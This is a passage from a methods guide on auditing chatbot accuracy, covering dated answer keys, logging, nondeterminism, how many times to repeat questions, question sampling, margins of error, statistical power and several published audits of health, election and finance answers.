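The same reply would have been right a year earlier. An answer key, the list of correct answers that raters use, therefore needs dates for any fact that can change. An entry might read:

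> **Question:** Who is the CEO of PayPal?
> **Correct answer:** Enrique Lores, since 1 March 2026
> **Outdated answer:** Alex Chriss
> **Last checked:** 8 August 2026, with a saved copy of the source

Including the outdated answer lets raters distinguish outdated replies from invented ones. This helps the team explain its results, because an outdated reply points to a failure to find or use current pages.

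Raters should judge each answer by the key for the day the chatbot gave it. If a guideline changes during the audit, the key needs two entries. For annual figures, the entry should name the year. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin asked ChatGPT how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", and ChatGPT missed that the limit on this tax-free saving was £20,000. The limit applies to a tax year, so a later team would have to look it up again before using the question.

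Breaking news needs particular care because evidence is still arriving. NewsGuard tests claims in the month when they are spreading, and its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating the tests later will probably give different results as chatbots begin to cite new debunks. To be fair, a chatbot's answer should be judged against what reliable sources had established when it was given, so early on the correct answer may be that nobody has confirmed the claim.

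### What to log for every answer

The team should save the cited pages on the day of the test. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports that only 58% of the 396,670 web addresses cited by chatbots could be downloaded without breaking the sites' rules on automated access. Even a complete set of citations will omit some of what the chatbot read. Amani and colleagues found that, depending on the chatbot, between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers were supported only by pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite.

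The log already records the version, the country and the full question. For each answer, it should also include:

- the search setting, whether the chatbot actually searched, and any queries it displayed
- the address of every source, including those listed only in a side panel, with a saved copy of the page
- whether memory, chat history and custom instructions were on, and what they contained
- the city of the internet connection, any VPN, and any location that the auditor stated or allowed the app to use
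- the language of the question, the app and the browser
- any words added to the question to make the chatbot search
- the date of the answer-key entry that the raters used

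## How many times, and on how many days, to ask each question

Even an unchanged chatbot gives different answers to the same question, and repeating the question shows how much they differ. But experts have to rate every extra answer, so auditors must decide whether to use the experts' time on repeats or on new questions.

### Why an unchanged chatbot gives different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate. For each token, the model scores every candidate. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one candidate at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours higher-scoring candidates. If the higher-scoring of two candidates has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1, it has an 88% chance at 0.5 and a 62% chance at 2. At zero, the software always takes the candidate with the highest score, so the same question should get the same answer.

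In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI lab Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

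The cause is rounding. Computers round at each step of a sum, so the order of the steps matters. For example, a computer gives 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). A server processes many users' questions in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. That size depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

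When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fix increased the time to produce 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42.

Commercial services have the same problem. Chauvin and colleagues sent identical requests to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and saw the model's probabilities for the next token fluctuate around a steady average. Someone auditing an app can't remove this variation, so they need to know how much it affects the result.

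### What repeats add to precision

An audit's average is uncertain for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, so another set of questions would give another average. The size of this effect depends on the *between-question variance*. The chatbot may also do well or badly on the same question by chance, which contributes the *within-question variance*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how the two combine when auditors ask n questions k times each:

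> variance of the average = (between-question variance ÷ n) + (within-question variance ÷ nk)

The square root of this is the standard error, and the usual margin of error is about twice the standard error.

Suppose a chatbot always answers 15 of 50 questions well, always gives problematic answers to another 15, and is equally likely to do either on the remaining 20. On average, half of its answers will be problematic, about the same as in the Tiller audit. If a question has probability p of getting a problematic answer, its within-question variance is p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 for each of the 20 uncertain questions and zero for the other 30, so the average is 0.10. The between-question variance is the average squared difference between each question's p and the overall mean of 0.5, which is 0.15.

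| Questions | Times asked | Answers to rate | Standard error for questions like these | Standard error for these questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 points | 4.5 points |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.5 | 0 |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

Most readers want to know how the chatbot does on questions like the ones in the audit, and the fourth column gives the standard error for that. Asking the 50 questions five times each instead of once lowers it only from 7.1 points to 5.8, while asking 250 questions once each lowers it to 3.2. Repeats reduce only the second part of the formula, so the standard error with 50 questions can't fall below 5.5.

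The last column is for auditors who only want to estimate how often the chatbot fails on these exact questions. The choice of questions then adds no uncertainty, and five repeats cut the standard error by more than half. An election office might use this column if it wants to test the 20 questions its voters ask most.

Measurements from programming tests suggest that repeats can add less than in the example. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each with each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, the model passed all five runs or failed all five. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the margin of error by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most, about the same as in the example.

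Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 and code that either works or doesn't. Advice from an app could vary more. If the questions' failure rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, as in one of Miller's examples, unlimited repeats would narrow the margin of error by 42%. Variation in wording matters here only if it changes the rating.

A common mistake is to treat 250 answers to 50 questions as 250 separate pieces of evidence. In the example, this gives a standard error of 3.2 points when the right figure is 5.8. Zhou and colleagues found that this mistake made margins of error for new problems about half as wide as they should have been. The team should instead average the ratings for each question, then calculate the standard error from the 50 averages.

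Setting the temperature to zero through an API isn't a good way to avoid repeats either. It changes the system under test, and it can turn random variation into differences between questions. At zero, the model may always correctly answer a true-or-false question it gets right 60% of the time at the normal setting, and always miss one it gets right 40% of the time. In the evenly spread example, Miller calculates that the between-question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats can't reduce it.

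### Choosing between a repeat and a new question

For a claim about questions in general, new questions are the better purchase unless they are expensive. Each needs an answer key, and a narrow subject may not have 250 sensible questions. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number of times to ask each question that makes the average most precise for a given budget:

> k = √(within-question variance ÷ between-question variance × cost of a new question ÷ cost of one more answer)

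Suppose a new question and its key take an hour to write, and each answer takes ten minutes to collect and rate. With the variances in the example, the best k is √(0.67 × 6), or about 2. In 80 hours, a team could ask 60 questions twice each, with a standard error of 5.8 points. The standard error would be 6.1 points if the team asked 68 questions once each, and 6.3 if it asked 43 questions five times each.

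These differences are small, so the team need not estimate its costs precisely. But asking each question five times is best only if a new question costs nearly 40 times as much as another answer to an existing one. That can happen when a computer marks the answers, as in the programming test, but is unlikely when experts mark them.

Asking each question twice also makes it possible to estimate the within-question variance, which a single asking can't reveal. With two answers per question and a yes-or-no rating, the estimate is half the share of questions whose two answers got different ratings. If the ratings differ for 10 of 50 questions, or 20%, the within-question variance is about 0.10. If half of all answers are problematic, the total variance is 0.25, which leaves 0.15 between questions. Inconsistent raters will make the chatbot look more random than it is.

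A team can start with a pilot on some of its questions. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half of their problems were enough to estimate roughly how much repeat runs could help on the other half.

Repeats help more when auditors compare two chatbots on the same questions. Questions that are hard for one chatbot tend to be hard for the other, so much of the between-question variance cancels out in the difference between their scores. Random variation in the answers then makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that this random variation was usually the larger part. On a set of 164 programming questions, repeats lowered the smallest significant difference from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the gain may differ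 for expert ratings of advice.

A team that asks each question several times could also vary the wording slightly. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats wording as another source of random variation that averaging reduces. This works only if every version asks for the same thing in the same format. Averaging can't remove the effect of a scoring method that stays the same throughout, so a team that doubts its method has to try another.

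### Rare dangerous answers

An average gives little information about rare but serious failures. Suppose a chatbot tells a person with chest pain to wait until Monday in 2% of its answers to one question. A team that asks the question five times has a 10% chance of seeing that advice at least once, compared with 87% for a team that asks 100 times.

Even 100 good answers don't show that the chatbot is safe. If the true failure rate were 3%, the chance of 100 good answers in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so by the usual standard the team can't rule out a rate of up to about 3%. With only five good answers, it can't rule out a rate of 45%. If there are no failures in at least 30 or so tries, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries, a shortcut called the rule of three. Getting the limit down to 1% therefore takes 300 good answers.

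The limit applies to one question that the team asked 100 times. If the team instead picks 100 questions at random from a larger pool, asks each one once, and gets only good answers, the average failure rate across the pool is probably below 3%. But the chatbot could still fail every time on one in 50 of the pool's questions.

Reporting only the worst answer creates the opposite problem. If the chance of a bad answer is p, the chance of at least one bad answer in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which grows with every repeat. Suppose a chatbot fails 5% of the time on each of 50 questions:

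| Times each question is asked | Average failure rate | Questions with at least one bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2 or 3 of 50 |
| 5 | 5% | 11 of 50 |
| 20 | 5% | 32 of 50 |

A team that asked each question 20 times could truthfully write that the chatbot gave dangerous advice on 32 of 50 questions. Many readers would take this to mean that most of its advice is dangerous, even though 95% of the answers were fine. The figure would also make this chatbot look far worse than an identical one that another team had asked each question only once.

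The worst answer is still worth publishing, because it shows that the failure can happen. The team should report how many of the answers failed that way, for example "one of 20 answers told the patient to wait", and use the average rate for comparisons.

### The RAND study of questions about suicide

Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) describes a study by McBain and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, that repeated its questions unusually many times. The team wrote 30 questions, and 13 clinical experts sorted them into five levels of self-harm risk, from very low (such as a request for suicide statistics) to very high (such as a request for details of a method).

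The team asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times, collecting 9,000 answers. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds*, the team used developer services such as Azure and Amazon Bedrock in October 2024, so the results apply to the models rather than the consumer apps.

The study measured whether the chatbots answered, not how good the answers were. It counted a response as direct if the chatbot answered the question, and as indirect if the chatbot declined or referred the user to a hotline, according to Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*. Classifying responses this way is much quicker than judging medical advice, which probably helped make 9,000 answers manageable.

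The research review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that ChatGPT and Claude answered the very-low-risk questions directly every time, and that all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. The chatbots were less consistent on the questions in between.

The repeats were most useful for those middle questions. If a chatbot answers a question directly half the time, asking once gives either a yes or a no, and both are misleading. With 100 repeats, the margin of error for each question is at most about 10 points. For the very-high-risk questions, 100 refusals in a row are reassuring, but the chatbot could still answer directly up to about 3% of the time.

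The study's estimates are less precise for questions about suicide in general, because it asked only 30. If the variances were the same as in the earlier example, the 3,000 answers from each chatbot would give a standard error of 7.1 points for its overall rate of direct answers. Asking 50 questions once each would give the same standard error. Asking each question 100 times therefore made sense for studying individual questions, but would have been a poor way to estimate an overall rate.

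### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact's fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For their first report, in October 2026, they rated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. The five criteria were factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

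Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive civic questions. However, some answers presented old figures or policies as current. In a few cases, models clearly failed to answer consistently, and in one of these a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Full Fact considers a chatbot consistent if it gives "materially the same answer to the same question over time", and when the wording changes. This is a sensible standard for users, who don't care why an answer changed. But an auditor who wants to explain a failure has to work out whether it came from chance, a change in the system or the web, or the chatbot's sensitivity to wording.

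The report's title, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes something that chance alone can produce. If a chatbot never changes and gets a question wrong one time in five, someone who asks it once a day for 70 days will see it go from wrong one day to right the next about 11 times. With a lasting change, the chatbot might instead be wrong on 30 of the first 35 days and only 3 of the last 35. Asking every day can reveal such a change and roughly when it happened, which a one-time audit usually can't.

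Full Fact promised in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish the results in full, which should let outsiders look for such patterns. The benchmark's weakness is its small number of questions. With the variances from the example, asking 22 questions 70 times each would still give a standard error of 8.3 points in an estimate for questions of that kind in general.

### Separating chance from change

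Repeats on the same day mostly show random variation, because the system has had little time to change. Repeats on different days also show any drift, meaning a change in the system or its sources over time. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 12,000 answers and found that variation between repeats made up 11–34% of the total variation. They caution that this figure includes other factors, such as server load and version changes, as well as true randomness.

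Auditors can separate randomness from drift by asking each question at least twice on each of two or more days. They then check whether ratings differ more often between answers from different days than between answers from the same day.

Asking the same 50 questions twice on one Monday and twice on the next gives 200 answers. Each question has two same-day pairs and four different-day pairs, so there are 100 same-day pairs and 200 different-day pairs in total. If nothing has changed, the ratings will differ in an average of 20% of both kinds of pair, because only the 20 uncertain questions vary and their ratings differ half the time.

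Suppose the company updates the chatbot between the two Mondays. Four questions switch from always getting good answers to always getting bad ones, and four others switch from always bad to always good. The average is still 50% on both days, so a team that looked only at the average would see no change. But the share of different-day pairs with different ratings rises to 36%, while the same-day figure stays at 20%. A permutation test that shuffles the day labels within each question can show whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. If the chatbot uses web search, the gap could also come from changes in the pages it finds.

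Spreading the repeats over several days also makes the average more precise if the chatbot's performance varies from day to day. Suppose its overall rate of problematic answers on a given day is typically about 4 percentage points above or below its long-run average. Asking 50 questions five times each on one day would then estimate the long-run average with a standard error of 7.1 points, because that day's deviation affects all 250 answers. Asking each question once a day for five days would reduce the standard error to 6.1 points, and the experts would still rate 250 answers.

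Spreading an audit over more days also gives the company more time to change the system. In monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues, each service had about 2.2 suspected changes a year at Fireworks, a host of open models, and 0.8 at Chutes, another host. At those rates, a two-week audit would have a 3–8% chance of overlapping with a change. Apps may well change more often, since three of the five systems that Vasilyev followed changed within a month.

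For most one-time audits, four or five days within one week are probably a good compromise. The team can ask every question once on one day and once on another, in random order, and vary the time of day in case the service behaves differently when it is busy. If the team can't ask every question twice, it can repeat only a random subset and use the daily probe set to look for changes.

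## Which questions to ask, and how many

New questions usually add more precision than repeats, so a team needs many of them. It can collect questions that people already ask, have experts write them, or word them to provoke errors. This choice determines the population, the larger set of questions that the audit's result applies to.

### Where questions come from

Outsiders can rarely get a random sample of what people type into a chatbot, so they often use search data instead. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, the wrist-injury audit published in November 2026, used Google Trends to find 41 phrases that people often searched for along with "tfcc", the abbreviation for a structure of cartilage and ligaments in the wrist. Two orthopaedic doctors removed 18 duplicates, seven vague phrases and five others, which left 11, such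 as "tfcc tear" and "tfcc mri". The team pasted these into the chatbots unchanged.

This method limits the influence of the doctors' own ideas about what patients ask. But someone who types "tfcc mri" into a search engine may write three sentences to a chatbot about their pain and their scan. Google Trends also doesn't show whether the searchers were patients, students or doctors.

Some searches are much more common than others. "Tfcc tear" had a popularity score of 80 and "tfcc exercises" a score of 6. If the scores are proportional to the number of searches, "tfcc tear" accounts for a third of searches for the 11 phrases. A chatbot that failed only on that phrase would have a failure rate of 9% if every question counted equally, but 33% if questions were weighted by popularity. Auditors should decide in advance which rate they will report.

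Experts can write questions about recent rule changes or mistakes that would make someone lose their vote, which a list of popular searches may miss. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the nonprofit Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) consulted current and former election officials about their questions. For each of ten US states, the researchers wrote seven standard questions, eight about that state's own rules, and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims.

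A direct question can make a chatbot look better informed than it is. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identifier on mail ballots, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When asked directly about this rule, chatbots mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the identifier, and only four of those explained the signature check. A voter who has never heard of the rule can only ask the broader question, so an audit should include both kinds of question.

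Experts are not especially good at predicting which questions will be hard for a chatbot. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, 2026 guidance from the US standards agency NIST, analysed the results of 22 language models on three sets of test questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A team that balances easy and hard questions by judgement may therefore get the balance wrong.

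A language model can also write the questions. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) used one to generate 22,066 questions and answers from the pages of gov.uk, the British government's website, in the style of Reddit posts. The model wrote about the same number of questions for every page, so subjects with more pages get more questions, regardless of how many people need those pages.

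A team with more questions than it can use should choose among them at random, perhaps taking a fixed number from each subject. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) warns that the average score on a subset often reflects how difficult those questions are. Random selection makes this error due to chance, so a margin of error can describe it, though the error remains.

### Questions meant to provoke errors

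According to BMJ Group, the Tiller team also meant its adversarial prompts to resemble common health queries. It is hard to say what population such prompts represent, other than prompts the same team might have written. They are useful for finding weaknesses, but the rate at which chatbots fail on them is not the failure rate that users encounter.

Suppose that 5% of the health questions people ask contain a false assumption. A chatbot gives problematic answers to half of these and to 15% of the rest. An audit that used only questions with false assumptions would report a failure rate of 50%, but the rate among users' questions would be:

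> 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 15% = 17%

Outsiders rarely know the 5% share, so they usually can't do this conversion. But they can put ordinary and provoking questions in separate sets and report a rate for each. Anyone who later learns the share can then work out the overall rate.

Provoking questions don't always produce more failures. In the ISD study, 29% of English answers to ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong. When asked leading questions in English, the models rejected the false or misleading claim 91% of the time and endorsed it 1% of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable, because an ordinary answer could fail by leaving out a deadline. But they show that a team can't assume its failure rate will be highest on provoking questions. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models did well on the leading questions because journalists had already debunked many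 of the claims. Five of the six models failed to refute a less concrete claim about ballot harvesting (collecting and returning other voters' ballots) in North Carolina.

The definition of failure can matter as much as the questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a Forum AI test, 90% of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. In the ISD study, 12% of English answers to ordinary questions were outdated or inaccurate. The two studies used different questions and criteria, so their figures don't contradict each other.

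### The margin of error on 49.6%

For a percentage from a fairly large random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is:

> 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of answers)

For the Tiller audit's 49.6% of 250 answers, this gives 6 points. But five chatbots answered each of the 50 prompts, so the answers, like repeats, aren't independent evidence. Several chatbots may fail on the same difficult prompt.

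Arizona voters have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix a signature that officials can't verify. In the ISD study, five of the six models gave the old limit of five business days in at least one language. Much of the official material online may still list the old limit, in which case asking a seventh model would add little.

Answers that tend to succeed or fail together form a cluster. The design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance:

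> design effect = 1 + (answers per cluster − 1) × correlation within clusters

If the five answers to each Tiller prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of 2.2, which raises it from 6 points to about 9. The 250 answers then give about the same precision as 114 independent ones.

| Figure | Margin of error |
|---|---|
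| All five chatbots, if the 250 answers were separate | 6 points |
| All five chatbots, correlation of 0.3 | 9 points |
| All five chatbots, correlation of 1 | 14 points |
| One chatbot, 50 answers | 14 points |

The 0.3 is an assumption, and a team that has its ratings doesn't need it. Miller gives a formula for calculating the standard error directly from the data, which can be done in a spreadsheet. For each prompt, the team subtracts the expected number of problematic answers (here 5 × 0.496, or 2.48) from the actual number and squares the result. It then adds up the 50 squares, takes the square root of the sum and divides by 250.

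Clustering can matter even in very large tests. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages and found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one.

These margins are for what NIST calls *generalized accuracy* (performance on questions like the 50 prompts) rather than *benchmark accuracy* (performance on those prompts alone). Two chatbots can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a team should specify which one it means. NIST also recommends considering mixed models, statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each chatbot's ability together. These can give narrower margins but rely on more assumptions, which are hard to check with only 50 questions.

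The Tiller team chose its prompts rather than drawing them at random. No formula can correct for that, so the true uncertainty about health questions in general is larger than any figure in the table.

### How large a gap an audit can detect

Before comparing chatbots, a team should calculate its audit's statistical power, the probability of detecting a gap of a given size if one exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% false-alarm rate. The smallest gap the team can detect with that power is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference.

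With 50 different questions for each of two chatbots and failure rates near 50%, that standard error is 10 points, so the smallest detectable gap is about 28 points. To tell a 50% failure rate from a 60% one, the team would need nearly 400 questions for each chatbot.

The Tiller audit found no significant overall difference between the chatbots, but with 50 answers from each, it could easily have missed a gap of 10 or 15 points. The result therefore doesn't show that the chatbots were equally good.

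Asking both chatbots the same questions makes the comparison more sensitive, by an amount that depends on how strongly their ratings are correlated:

| Correlation between the two chatbots' ratings | Smallest gap that 50 questions can detect | Questions needed to tell 50% from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0, or different questions for each chatbot | 28 points | 384 per chatbot |
| 0.3 | 23 points | 269 |
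| 0.5 | 20 points | 192 |

The team gets this benefit only if it analyses the answers in pairs. With yes-or-no ratings it can use McNemar's test, which ignores the questions on which both chatbots did equally well. Suppose two chatbots answer the same 50 questions:

| | B's answer is problematic | B's answer is fine |
|---|---|---|
| **A's answer is problematic** | 18 | 10 |
| **A's answer is fine** | 2 | 20 |

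Chatbot A fails on 56% of the questions and chatbot B on 40%. A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the 16-point gap could well be chance. McNemar's test uses only the 12 questions on which the ratings differ, which split 10 to 2 in B's favor. If the chatbots were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen only 4% of the time, which is significant evidence that B is better.

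Even with pairing, detecting small differences takes many questions. In an example with continuous scores and a correlation of 0.5, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. Few teams of experts could rate that many answers from several chatbots. Most should plan to detect gaps of 20 points or more and accept that they can't rank chatbots closer than that.

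### Eleven questions about a wrist injury

Small audits are common. Luo and colleagues used 15 search terms, and the wrist-injury team used the 11 that remained after screening, without calculating a sample size. The wrist-injury team found inaccurate or misleading statements in 4 of 11 answers from Copilot, 4 of 11 from Gemini, and none from ChatGPT or Perplexity.

The 4 to 0 split doesn't establish that ChatGPT is safer than Gemini for this subject. If the two were equally likely to fail, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 9% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which treats the two chatbots' answers as independent. McNemar's test, which pairs the answers by question, gives a p-value of 0.125, because the chatbots differ on only four questions and four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. It can't reach the 5% level unless at least six questions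 differ.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that Fisher's test is too cautious with small samples. It recommends a Bayesian method that first treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the data. For these counts, the method gives a 98% probability that Gemini's failure rate is higher than ChatGPT's.

That looks much stronger than a p-value of 0.09, but four chatbots make six pairs, and this is one of the four pairs with the biggest gap. It is fairer to ask first whether all four chatbots could have the same failure rate. If they did, and the answers were independent, eight misleading answers would be spread this unevenly only about 1.5% of the time. The audit is therefore decent evidence that the chatbots' failure rates differ, but weak evidence about any particular pair.

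The usual formula for the margin of error also breaks down in such a small audit. ChatGPT's failure rate was 0%, for which the formula gives a margin of zero, as if 11 good answers had proved that it never fails. Other methods give more sensible 95% intervals:

| Method | 0 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0–0% | 8–65% |
| Wilson | 0–26% | 15–65% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0–28% | 11–69% |
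| Bayesian, all rates equally likely at first | 0–26% | 15–65% |

By the most cautious of these, ChatGPT's true failure rate on questions like these could be as high as 28%.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data for which the true rate was known. Even with 100 questions, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson or Bayesian intervals because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. Free statistical software can calculate all three.

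The choice of formula matters less with 50 questions and a failure rate near 50%. For 25 failures in 50, the usual formula gives 36–64% and Wilson gives 37–63%. But for one dangerous answer in 50, the usual formula gives an impossible range of −2% to 6%, while Wilson gives 0.4% to 10.5%. Miller's advice to use the usual formula suits tests with hundreds or thousands of questions, so it conflicts with Bowyer and colleagues' advice less than their title suggests.

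None of these intervals accounts for clustering. In simulations with clustered questions and small samples, Bowyer and colleagues got reliable intervals only from a Bayesian model that included the clusters. A team without a statistician can avoid the problem by reporting each chatbot separately and not asking several versions of the same question.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Five chatbots make ten pairs, so a team that compares every pair needs to correct for false alarms. Holm's method controls false alarms as well as the Bonferroni correction does and misses fewer real differences. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by that number minus one, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match.

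For p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, Holm's method gives adjusted values of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.04, so all three remain significant at the 0.05 level. Only the first would remain significant with Bonferroni, which would set the threshold at 0.017.

The Tiller audit's finding about Grok had a p-value of 0.038. If the team had made the same check for each of the five chatbots, Holm's method would have multiplied this by five, giving 0.19. The evidence would then be too weak to single out Grok, though it would be a good reason to test Grok again with new questions.

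The wrist-injury team did use Holm's method for its scores on quality, transparency and readability. On DISCERN, a questionnaire about the quality of treatment information, the corrected p-value for a difference between chatbots was 0.056 with one test and 0.045 with another. These results are nearly the same, and the fact that only the second is below 0.05 is no reason to interpret them differently.

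Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power. With 50 shared questions and a correlation of 0.3, the smallest detectable gap grows from 23 points for one comparison to about 31 for ten pairwise comparisons with a Bonferroni correction. A team can avoid most of this loss by choosing one or two main comparisons before collecting any answers. It can still report the others as suggestions for later audits.

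### Larger audits that experts can't fully read

A team can narrow its margins of error by asking many more questions, but then a person or a program has to rate all the answers. The ISD study and the CitizenQuery benchmark handled this differently.

In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues asked six models 200 questions, once in English and once in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. They reached five of the models through an API and typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand. They rated 1,800 answers to ordinary questions and 600 to leading ones.

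The study's 150 ordinary questions per language were enough to detect differences that the smaller audits would probably have missed. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64%, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Across all models, the share of such answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. But Gemini's 84% is too close to GPT-5.5's 89% to rank the two with confidence, and each figure for one model in one state rests on only 30 answers to 15 questions. The study also deliberately covered states with recent rule changes or disputes, so its rates don't describe the whole country.

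For the ordinary questions, a language model first compared each answer with a prepared answer key and looked for errors. Seven analysts then coded the answers by hand. At ten minutes per answer, the coding would take 300 hours, which is possible for a team of seven but not for two doctors in their spare time. The model's first pass probably saved time, though analysts may be less likely to notice an omission that the model missed.

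For the leading questions, a language model coded all the answers, and analysts checked 5% of them, or about 30. They put its accuracy at 92–100%. That is good enough to support the main finding, that models usually rejected false claims, but not the rate at which they endorsed them. The coding model found only 11 endorsements in 600 answers. If it had missed an endorsement in 3% of the other 589, there would be about 18 more. An error rate of 3% would still be quite possible even if the model had coded all 30 checked answers correctly.

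To measure a rare failure, people should read every answer the model codes as a failure or unclear, and a random sample of the rest. In the ISD study, the first group would have been only about 60 answers.

The CitizenQuery benchmark is much larger, with 22,066 questions. Majithia and colleagues, working with the Open Data Institute, tested seven models on 7,355 of them and four OpenAI models on 500. The main test produced about 53,000 answers, which would take one expert more than four years to read at ten minutes each. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, therefore judged them. It split each answer into claims and checked whether the expected answer, also written by a language model, supported each one.

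The score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the chatbot's claims that the expected answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, capped at 1.

> score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer contains five facts, and a chatbot states all five along with five other correct claims. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so it scores 0.67. It would get the same score if the other five claims were invented. The score also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong deadline lowers it no more than an error in an office's opening hours.

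The scores suggest that the judge was lenient, too. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.956, which is possible only if the judge found support for at least 92% of the claims in a typical answer. Yet its answers contained on average 14 more claims than the expected answers had facts. Human checkers found that the claims in an answer rarely overlapped, so it seems unlikely that the expected answers supported nearly all of them. The checkers reported only minor disagreements with the judge, but they looked at samples of just 100 outputs.

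The judge was also one of the models being tested. Its average score of 0.842 was higher than ChatGPT 5.2's 0.810, even though it is far smaller. Majithia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers. With 7,355 questions, the margin of error on its score is only about half a point on a 100-point scale, but that margin covers only chance. Asking more questions would reduce it further without correcting any bias in the judge.

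The benchmark is still useful despite these problems. It covers 16 areas of government and can show where scores are unusually low, so experts could then read the answers in those areas. The study also found a long tail of bad answers that average scores hid, and an audit of 11 questions would be unlikely to reveal it. But an audit of 100 random questions, with experts reading every answer in full, would give a more trustworthy estimate of how often citizens receive harmful advice, even with a margin of error of 10 points.

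### What a small audit can prove

A single answer can show that a failure happens. Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked five AI tools 15 questions about personal finance. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that doesn't exist and sent users to the Pensions Advisory Service, which had closed. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave out-of-date capital gains tax rates.

Google replied that 15 queries are "not a representative sample size". That is a fair objection to the overall scores, which ranged from 60% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 68% for Gemini, because an 8-point gap on 15 questions may well be chance. But it doesn't apply to the named errors, because the tax rates were wrong however many other questions Which? asked.

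In its reply, Google also confuses sample size with representativeness. Fifteen questions drawn at random from what users ask would be representative, though the resulting figure would be imprecise. Using fifteen thousand prompts would make the figure precise, but it still wouldn't describe ordinary use if the prompts were written to provoke errors.

OpenAI said its own tests with search enabled gave different results. That could mean the errors were rare, the settings differed or the system had changed, but OpenAI's results don't show that ChatGPT never made the errors.

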